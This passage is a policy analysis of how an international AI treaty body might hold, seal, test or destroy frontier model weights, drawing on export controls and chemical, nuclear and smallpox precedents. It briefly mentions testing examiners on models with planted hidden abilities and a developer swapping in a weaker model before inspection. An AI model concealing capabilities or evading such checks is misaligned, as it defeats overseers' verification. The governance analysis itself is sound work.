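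Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 foreign destinations for which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have approved an export license. The list included the Netherlands but not Switzerland or Austria, so a license would have been much easier to get for a treaty body in The Hague than for one in Geneva or Vienna.

The letter to Anthropic used a different power, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern and covered the company's foreign employees.

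The letter's legal basis was weak. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but restricted every foreign national. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argued that using a hosted model isn't an export. The government withdrew the restriction a week later.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter of 26 June, which freed the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. According to Accascina, the list covered roughly a hundred American institutions. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, which removed the requirement for everyone.

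The government cleared the foreign staff of a list of organisations in a single letter, so it could do the same for a treaty body's examiners. American export rules already contain a licence exception for items that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical-weapons inspectors need for official inspections. A treaty could oblige every member to create a similar exception for models.

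But the government also ended foreign access in an afternoon. If State A were the United States, a similar letter could stop the examiners mid-test, even if they were only sending prompts to an enclave. Legislation would have to establish the exception and bar officials from suspending it while a case is open.

The November rule removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it could still affect where a treaty body tests models. BIS (2026) says it aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its rules.

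Exporters now need a US licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s. A treaty body could fine-tune a trillion-parameter Chinese model on 200 H100s, well below that threshold, but a larger shared facility might need permission from the US government. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, a plausible neutral host, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

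### Classified models

If State A classified the weights, for example because its armed forces used the model, no export licence would be enough. Governments have insisted on protecting military secrets in earlier treaties. Under its 2009 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States can exclude nuclear inspectors from activities of direct national security significance. In 1997, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad.

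A copy of a model's weights reveals much more than a chemical sample, so the Senate would probably demand at least as much protection for it. But a complete exemption for classified models would make a treaty hard to sustain, because a state could classify any model it wanted to hide, and each government would have to accept that its rival's military models were exempt. A narrower rule could keep classified weights inside the country but still require testing there by a small group of examiners whom both sides accepted.

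### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Technology companies also have an argument from trade law. Several trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of entering their market. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, covers source code and any algorithm "expressed in that source code".

Weights probably fall outside this wording, because source code is instructions written by a programmer, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. A developer could reply that weights determine what a model does, as written instructions do in ordinary software, and that the clause is pointless if it protects a short program but not the valuable file that the program runs. This reply is difficult to make because the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps. However, the treaty body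 would also need the program that runs the weights, which is source code.

The agreement has an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, with safeguards against disclosure. State B's complaint would fit this exception if a national regulator handled it. A central deposit fits it poorly, because the treaty body isn't a regulator of any one country and the routine deposit of every new model isn't a specific investigation.

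The clause is still weak grounds for objecting to an AI treaty. It protects only foreign companies, so it wouldn't stop the United States from requiring a deposit from an American developer. Governments that sign an AI treaty can also agree that it takes priority over their trade agreements. The United States stopped supporting source-code clauses in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

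### What regulators can already demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if documents from the developer don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that affects the whole Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It sets the detailed procedure in implementing rules. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

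Article 92 doesn't mention weights. Its reference to technical means is broad enough to cover white-box access, but a right of access isn't obviously a right to take a copy. A developer told to hand over a copy would very likely challenge the demand in court.

A US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which could ask for code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

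The US government's current access depends on consent. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the June order as a voluntary framework.

| Measure | What the authority can ask for | Must the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access by technical means, including source code | Yes |
| US Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and weights | Yes, if it became law |
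| US executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it | No |

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a developer that agrees to such access knows the conditions it is accepting.

Developers accept some oversight. While protesting against the June directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised designated American agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power for tests, and help from its staff, but it didn't offer them the weights. This arrangement, like the embedded evaluators that developers accepted this autumn, gives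 outsiders access on the company's own machines.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that a demand for model weights is politically conceivable in Washington. But the weights would go to an American department that already guards nuclear-weapons secrets, and senators who trust that department may well refuse to send them to an international body.

### Why other states may prefer a common store

Most countries have no frontier developer and would see these objections differently. If examiners can work only with permission from Washington or Beijing, every finding depends on a government that may have something to hide. Accascina argues that the world's other 191 states should get the same assurance about AI safety that Britain and the United States get from their own testing bodies. He notes that European officials publicly complained after the selective release of Mythos 5 about depending on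 Washington.

The events of June support this argument for a central deposit. A state that can end a visit or switch off an enclave can do so whenever it chooses, but a copy already held by the treaty body would remain available. The same deposit rule would apply to American and Chinese models, and experts from smaller countries could help test both.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. He argues that most nations will reject a binding agreement if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries accepted restrictions in return for a promise of shared peaceful technology, but many poorer countries believe that the nuclear powers didn't keep that promise.

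Stauffacher doesn't propose a store of weights, though, and his argument only partly supports one. The access he wants comes from open models, shared regional computing and money for development. Locking weights away would provide none of these, and a treaty body's custody of a rival model wouldn't help a country that needs a model for its hospitals.

A central store could also be unfair, even if it is international. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, while smaller countries could not. The store would probably also need American chips. Countries without developers should perhaps care less about where the weights are stored than about who appoints the examiners, who can block a test and who sees the result.

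### National custodians answerable to the treaty body

A compromise would keep the weights in State A but take one copy out of the developer's control. The arrangement could work as follows:

1. State A passes a law that appoints a custodian, such as its national testing institute, and gives the custodian legal duties to the treaty body.
2. The developer gives the custodian an encrypted copy of the weights and everything needed to run them. The treaty body receives the hash.
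3. The custodian and the treaty body each hold part of the key, so neither can open the copy alone.
4. After a complaint, the custodian must make the model available for testing within a fixed time. Its own staff handle the weights, while foreign examiners choose the tests and read the replies.
5. If the custodian refuses or misses the deadline, the treaty body reports this to every member, and the treaty treats an unjustified refusal as a breach.

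This arrangement is sealing in place with a public institution as host. The treaty body can block any use of the sealed copy but can't force a test.

Having a domestic institution hold the weights answers most of the legal objections. The developer could sue the institution, or the government behind it, under familiar law. The weights would stay in the country, and foreign examiners who read only the model's replies would have a good argument that they had received no export, though a licence exception would still be wise. A national regulator's demand for the weights in a particular case would also fit the exception in the source-code clauses.

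Under nuclear safeguards, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them independently. Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. Similarly, a custodian of model weights in one state could have observers from another, who would watch the staff and machines without access to the weights.

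State B might still doubt that the custodian was independent. Its staff would be citizens of State A, paid by State A, and could weaken a fine-tuning run without the observers noticing. The checks for an on-site review, such as first teaching the model an invented language, would help. A rule that lets foreign examiners handle the weights themselves if these checks fail would also help, although State A would find that rule hardest to accept.

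In a serious crisis, State A could order its custodian to ignore the treaty. It could also destroy the copy of the weights. A second encrypted copy in a neutral country would survive, but nobody could open it until State A's custodian released its part of the key.

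## Disputed, banned, abandoned and jointly built models

A national custodian would probably be enough for routine oversight. Relying on one is harder when another state has made an accusation, the treaty has banned the model, the owner has gone bankrupt or left the treaty, or several states built the model together. International bodies that faced similar problems with nerve agents, uranium and smallpox usually sampled, counted or inspected the material while somebody else held it.

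| Case | Material | Who held it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspections, since 1997 | Samples | The chemical-weapons organisation and laboratories it had approved | Evidence |
| Syria, 2014 | 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | An American ship and plants in three countries | Destruction |
| Iran, 2015 | Over 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Russia | Keeping it out of Iran's reach |
| Smallpox, since the 1980s | Live virus | The United States and Russia | Research |
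| Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg of highly enriched uranium | The United States | Securing abandoned material |
| Nuclear fuel bank, since 2019 | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | The International Atomic Energy Agency, at a Kazakh plant | Supply |

### Evidence in a dispute

The closest precedent for State B's complaint is how the OPCW, the chemical-weapons organisation, handles samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires inspectors to analyse samples on site where possible, and lets the inspected state keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. If samples leave the site, at least two approved laboratories must test them, and the OPCW's director-general is responsible for their security.

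Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site, and set aside five in case other laboratories need them. Timperley, Forman and colleagues (2018) write in *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* that two laboratories in different countries do the analysis without knowing each other's results. The OPCW accepts that a chemical is present only if both find it. Laboratories also have to pass regular tests on samples with planted chemicals, and they lose their approval if they report a chemical that isn't there.

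The OPCW acted as a second examiner in 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England. Britain had already identified the nerve agent, but Russia disputed its account. OPCW (2018) records that its team took blood samples from the three victims under a full chain of custody, for its approved laboratories to analyse. This gave other governments a result that didn't depend on British scientists.

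State B's complaint would be more hostile than the British case, because Britain had invited the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but according to the OPCW, none had taken place by 2014.

For State A's model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Before telling State A about the complaint, the treaty body sends several thousand prompts to the public service from ordinary accounts and stores the replies.
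2. It notifies State A. The developer has 24 hours to lodge a hash of every version in use.
3. The treaty body compares these hashes with any that the developer registered earlier, and compares the model's replies with the stored ones.
4. The developer copies the model and everything needed to run it onto an encrypted drive. The examiners check the hash and seal the drive in a safe at the site, and several holders each take a share of the key.
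5. A first team examines the developer's working copy and gives a verdict.
6. If either state appeals, a second team from other countries opens the sealed copy, checks its hash and tests it again.
7. After the last appeal, both sides watch the holders destroy their shares of the key.

The first step matters most if the developer never registered the model. The developer could then swap in a weaker one during those 24 hours, and the stored replies might be the only evidence of the swap.

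Weights are easier to preserve than chemicals. The OPCW had to ask its scientific advisers how long stored samples could be kept before they degraded too much to give credible results, whereas a matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed. Examiners also don't need eight portions, because they can reuse one file, and each extra copy would also have to be guarded.

The rule that both laboratories must agree is harder to transfer to AI models. A chemical is either in the sample or not, but examiners may fail to draw out a model's capability because they aren't skilled enough. Suppose State A's model exceeds the limit, and each team has an independent 70% chance of demonstrating this. If both must succeed, the treaty body proves the breach only 49% of the time (0.7²). If one success is enough, it does so 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²), but one careless team could then cause an innocent state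 to be found in breach.

A better rule would have the second team work blind for a fixed period, then open the first team's log and run its successful prompts on the sealed copy. The finding of a breach would stand if the model gave the same help and biologists who had not worked with either team judged that help to be sound. A clearance would also be more convincing if neither team found a breach, since the chance of missing a real one would fall from 30% to 9% if their misses were independent. The actual chance would be higher if both teams used similar methods, as they probably would.

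The treaty body could also test its examiners on models with planted abilities, like those in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. It should suspend teams that report an ability that isn't there. The examiners in that experiment would have been suspended, because they wrongly flagged honest models.

The least intrusive alternative is an order to preserve the file. The developer would keep the file and the treaty body would hold only its hash. If the file disappeared, the treaty body would presume that it had contained evidence of a breach. Courts often treat destroyed evidence similarly. But a guilty state might prefer that presumption to a proven breach, since it could blame a disk failure and ask friendly governments to believe it.

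Keeping a sealed drive burdens the developer little more than keeping the file, and losing it would be much harder to explain. Central deposit would also protect against State A destroying or withholding the drive. That might be worth the extra risk of theft if State A had broken seals before. For a first complaint, sealing in place is probably enough, and it is closer to the chemical rules, which also prefer analysis on site.

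### A model ruled unlawful

If the second team confirms the breach, the treaty may require State A to give up the model. Arms-control agreements often require forbidden material to be removed, as happened in Syria.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack near Damascus. In July 2014, OPCW (2014) announced that all 1,300 tonnes of chemicals removed from the country had reached destruction facilities. About 600 tonnes went to the American ship *Cape Ray*, and the rest to commercial plants in Finland, Britain and the United States. According to a later statement, OPCW (2014), the ship's crew neutralised 581 tonnes of an ingredient for the nerve agent sarin and 19.8 tonnes of mustard agent on board.

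Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in December 2015 under that year's nuclear deal. A ship took more than 25,000 pounds of it (over 11 tonnes) to Russia. US Secretary of State Kerry said in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* that the shipment more than tripled the two to three months Iran would have needed to obtain enough material for a weapon. Sanger and Kramer (2015) reported in *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* that Iran received natural uranium in exchange.

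The OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the material that left the country, but states or companies held it. Both removals worked because the previous holder no longer had the material. State A, by contrast, could hand over a drive containing its model and keep a copy.

Even for physical weapons, removal covered only what Syria had declared. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission reported in its *Statement on the complete removal of declared chemical weapons materials* (2014) that 100% of the declared material had been destroyed or removed. Less than three years later, a sarin attack struck the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Timperley and colleagues note that a joint OPCW-UN investigation blamed the Syrian army, a conclusion some states contested.

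Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspected another 100. The inspectors found these weapons only after a new government let them in. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), the new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors interview witnesses. Finding these aerial bombs took 12 years and a revolution, and a memory card holding model weights is much easier to hide, so nobody should expect inspectors to find every copy.

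An honest developer would also struggle to delete everything. Suppose it has 50 copies on servers, in backups and with cloud companies, and a 99% chance of properly erasing each one. The chance that none survives is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so there is a 39% chance that at least one copy remains, even though the developer did its best. The treaty body could watch the developer wipe a particular drive, but it couldn't watch the developer wipe a drive that everyone had forgotten.

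By Kerry's measure, the time a state would need to regain what it gave up, that last copy matters a great deal. Suppose the developer trained State A's model on 20 trillion tokens, using all its parameters for each one. The training took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Repeating it on 50,000 Nvidia H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 70 days, and inspectors monitoring large data centres would have a good chance of noticing. With a hidden copy, State A could have the model running on one server within minutes.

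A ban can still do some good. State A would have to withdraw the model from public service, which anyone can check, and employees would know that using it was illegal. The treaty body could achieve this without holding a copy, by supervising the deletion of every known copy, keeping the hash, monitoring large data centres and protecting whistleblowers.

Custody would have to add something to these measures, and it might do so by helping to identify stray copies. If police seized a server holding an unknown model, examiners could compare its weights with those of the banned one. This would work even if someone had rounded or lightly fine-tuned the copy's weights. But the treaty body wouldn't need the whole file for this. A random sample of a million weights takes up one megabyte, a millionth of State A's model, and would be useless for running it. A careful thief could rearrange the model's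 internal units without changing what it does, so that the sample no longer lined up. Examiners might then need a complete layer to match the units again, which is still much less than the whole model.

A sealed copy would also let the treaty body return the model if an appeal succeeded or the parties later relaxed the limit. This is fair to the developer, but it justifies keeping the copy only until the appeal ends. Research into what a leaked version could do does require a full copy. Scientists might use the model to identify pathogens it can help design, then check whether vaccines or DNA-order screening would stop them.

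### Keeping a banned model for research

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar choice after it declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, when dozens of laboratories still had the virus. WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or send them to one of two places, and by the mid-1980s only an American centre in Atlanta and a Soviet institute in Moscow officially had any. The Soviet stock later moved to a laboratory in Siberia. WHO owns neither laboratory, but it inspects both regularly, and a WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus.

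This shows that a treaty body can supervise dangerous material without taking custody of it. Inspection is manageable because there are only two sites, and the two states accept the arrangement partly because neither has to give up its stock while the other keeps one. For State A's model, a national institute could keep the only authorised copy, with a treaty body approving each experiment.

The smallpox arrangement has had failures that would matter even more for weights. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six old, undeclared vials of smallpox virus, and tests found live virus in two of them. A defector from the Soviet weapons programme said that his country had produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s, when it was one of the two official custodians.

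Temporary storage can also become permanent. WHO's members planned to destroy the remaining smallpox virus by the end of 1993 but have kept postponing it, usually because researchers wanted to finish work on vaccines, drugs or tests. The treaty body should expect similar requests from researchers studying a banned model. It could require the key holders to destroy their shares after two years unless the members voted to keep the model.

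Destroying the last copy also achieves less if somebody can recreate it. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. If developers publish models with the same abilities as State A's banned model, a sealed copy of it will no longer add much danger. The copy will also be of little use for research, because scientists can study the public models.

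### A developer that fails

Bankruptcy could leave a dangerous model without a responsible owner. A bankruptcy court normally tries to raise as much money as possible for the creditors, and the weights may be the company's most valuable remaining asset. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen American states went to court over the sale of its customers' data. A non-profit run by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million. A failed AI developer might attract a buyer that wanted the weights but not the treaty duties attached to them.

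It would be worse if nobody bought the company. Engineers would leave and security contracts would lapse, while copies of the weights remained with cloud providers or on former employees' machines. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had left behind when it moved. The radioactive caesium inside killed four people, though nobody had meant to misuse it.

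When the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakhstan inherited about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for many bombs, in a poorly protected factory in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Kazakhstan didn't want the uranium and told the United States about it. In 1994, an American team packed it up and flew it to Tennessee, and Kazakhstan received compensation. This is a good precedent for custody because the holder agreed and the material left the country. But the custodian already had nuclear weapons, so the uranium gave it no new ability.

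Custody of an abandoned model would meet less resistance than custody of a successful company's product, because the developer would no longer have a business to protect. Its creditors, however, would still raise the trade-secret objection. If a buyer had offered $500 million for the weights and the treaty body locked them away, the creditors would want compensation for the lost sale.

A treaty could do much of what is needed without giving the treaty body custody. It could bar anyone from selling a model above the capability limit without notifying the treaty body, and make the buyer take over all the seller's duties. It could also require large developers to pay in advance for a year of guarded storage, as American nuclear operators must set aside money to dismantle their plants. If no suitable buyer appeared, the national testing institute could take one copy and supervise the deletion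 of the rest.

The treaty body would have a good claim to custody if the home state had no capable institute or asked for help as Kazakhstan did. It should take the model only for a fixed period while it looked for a lawful owner. If it found none, it should destroy its copy, although other copies might survive on machines that the company's remaining staff didn't know about.

### A state that withdraws

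Most arms-control treaties let a state leave after giving notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months. Article XV of the draft requires the departing state to help certify, during those 12 months, that it won't be able to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems.

The state would have to move all its large clusters of AI chips and its "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) to a place approved by the treaty's executive council, or make them permanently unusable. The draft's only example of such an asset is equipment for making advanced chips, and it doesn't mention weights.

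This leaves a gap below the draft's threshold for a large cluster, which is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s. Eight Nvidia H200s have half that power but enough memory for State A's model. State A could therefore give up every large cluster and still run the model on one small server. That server could support very few users, but a military laboratory might not need to support many.

A government could argue that the list already includes weights. A capable model can help researchers build a better one, so it could count as "ASI-enabling", and the state has to show that it can't deploy dangerous systems. The opposite reading is also plausible, because chips and chip-making machines are physical objects that inspectors can remove. The draft's other penalties focus on hardware too. The executive council can require a state that breaks the agreement to give up AI hardware, but the clause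 doesn't mention models.

Adding weights to the list would make the duty clearer, but no easier to check. A state that planned to leave would have a year to hide a copy, and probably longer, since it would decide before giving notice. The rule could also discourage states from joining, because they might lose models they had built lawfully before the agreement.

A narrower rule would probably work better. The state would have to shut down any model that the treaty had already banned and delete foreign companies' models from data centres on its territory while the owners watched. For its own lawful models, it would declare their hashes and accept inspection until the notice period ended. The limits on chips would still be the main constraint, because they would prevent the state from training a successor or serving many users.

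The treaty should also settle what happens to a copy that the treaty body holds when a state withdraws. State A would want its copy back as soon as it gave notice of withdrawal. If the treaty body had to return it, a state under suspicion could end an investigation by leaving. If the treaty body could keep it indefinitely, other governments might study it to prepare for a conflict with State A, and no state would want to make a deposit. The copy could stay sealed until all cases opened before State A gave notice had ended, and the holders would then destroy the key.

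The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses this to argue that agreements depend on continuing support from governments. A state can also stop cooperating without withdrawing. Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limits, and it shut inspectors out of its main nuclear sites after Israeli and American strikes in June 2025. Inspectors had still not regained access in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council.

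Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That stock at least doesn't include the uranium Iran shipped out in 2015. If State A deposited a copy of its model, however, it could still have other copies and might have trained them further.

### A model that several states build

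Custody raises different issues when the treaty body develops the model itself, because it would then hold the original weights and no company would have a trade secret to lose. Some proposals go further and would make the body the only lawful developer of advanced AI.

The idea comes from the early nuclear era. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, published a plan written largely by advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The advisers thought inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear programmes, because the same mines and plants could serve peaceful or military ends. An international authority would therefore own the uranium and run every dangerous plant, and states would do only safer work, under licence.

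Giving an international authority the sole right to operate uranium mines would have made inspection simpler, because any other mine inspectors found would have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own.

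Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which he wanted no state to be able to veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A modern plan would face the same dispute over timing, since the country with the best model would want to hand it over last.

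Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a similar monopoly for AI. Only their consortium would be allowed to train models above a computing threshold, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. It would work on an isolated network in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. It would try to develop safer designs before more capable ones and share the benefits among its members, starting with scientific discoveries. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue elsewhere.

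The consortium would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models. Unless it trained its own versions, it would need weights from the companies that built them. It might therefore start as a central deposit and face all the objections that developers have to one. On the earlier assumptions, State A's model took about 120 times the proposed limit to train, so the treaty would also have to specify whether the developer could keep using it.

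Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give a reason to consider an international monopoly. They find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they think the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or an agreement to stop the technology spreading is most feasible.

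A monopoly could remove much of the need for white-box visits, but not the need to monitor chips. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine an outside model's weights to judge its capability, because the training run would be illegal. They would still have to find the run, and Wasil points out that a joint laboratory needs some way to detect unauthorised projects. Hidden copies of older models would also remain a problem.

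It would also concentrate a great deal of power. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's later systems to automate a large share of economic work, so whoever controlled access could reward allies and punish opponents. They accept that security may require many members to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own projects without seeing what the consortium was building. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. Whether it provided that oversight would depend on who could vote, who could veto decisions and who could inspect its work.

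Spreading the laboratory among several countries, as Acheson and Lilienthal's group wanted for nuclear plants, might stop any one host from dominating it. But a host that seized a reactor would get one reactor, and a host that seized a complete set of weights would get the whole model. Suppose there are ten sites, and each host has an independent 1% chance of seizing its site in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

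1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

or about ten times the risk at a single site. The other hosts would still have the model, so no country would gain a monopoly, but one would have it outside the agreed controls. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories and acknowledge that it would be harder to secure and control.

The consortium also shouldn't judge the safety of its own models. A separate inspectorate could hold some shares of the key, so that the laboratory couldn't release or widely deploy a model without outside consent. *International AI Institutions* asks whether AI may need an institution that both promotes the technology and checks for its misuse, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. But the agency doesn't build reactors, so it doesn't have to inspect its own products.

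A joint laboratory without a monopoly would be less intrusive. Countries could share the costs of safety research while developers continued their own work under national rules and treaty inspections. This would avoid giving one institution control over all advanced AI, but it wouldn't end the race between developers, which is the main reason to propose a monopoly. In either case, custody of the laboratory's own weights would be justified because somebody has to keep them, but this wouldn't give the treaty body a claim to anyone else's weights.

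### A bank that supplies models

The International Atomic Energy Agency does own one large stock of nuclear material. Its fuel bank in Ust-Kamenogorsk, at the factory from which the Americans removed the abandoned uranium, contains 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. A country that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere because of a political dispute can apply to buy it from the bank, provided that it has complied with its nuclear safeguards. Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding the bank.

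The bank is meant to make national enrichment plants less necessary, because a country that trusts it has less reason to build a plant that could also make material for bombs. An AI treaty might offer something similar to countries without frontier developers, some of which lost access to Fable 5 in June when the US government restricted it. The treaty body could hold a licensed model and use it to answer queries from hospitals or public agencies if their usual supplier cut them off. These users would receive the model's replies but not its weights.

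Such a bank would have to connect to its users, whereas a store for disputed or banned models should have no outside connection. The treaty body would need two separate systems, and it shouldn't move a model from the first to the second without a new agreement with the owner. A commercial developer might license a model for emergencies, but would be unlikely to license one that competed with its own service every day.

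Uranium also keeps for decades, while a stored model may seem outdated within a year. The treaty body would need a steady supply of new models, or it would have to offer models well behind the best. Countries can already get older models without custody by running open-weight models on shared computers. They would be a few months behind, but no treaty body or foreign government could switch the models off.
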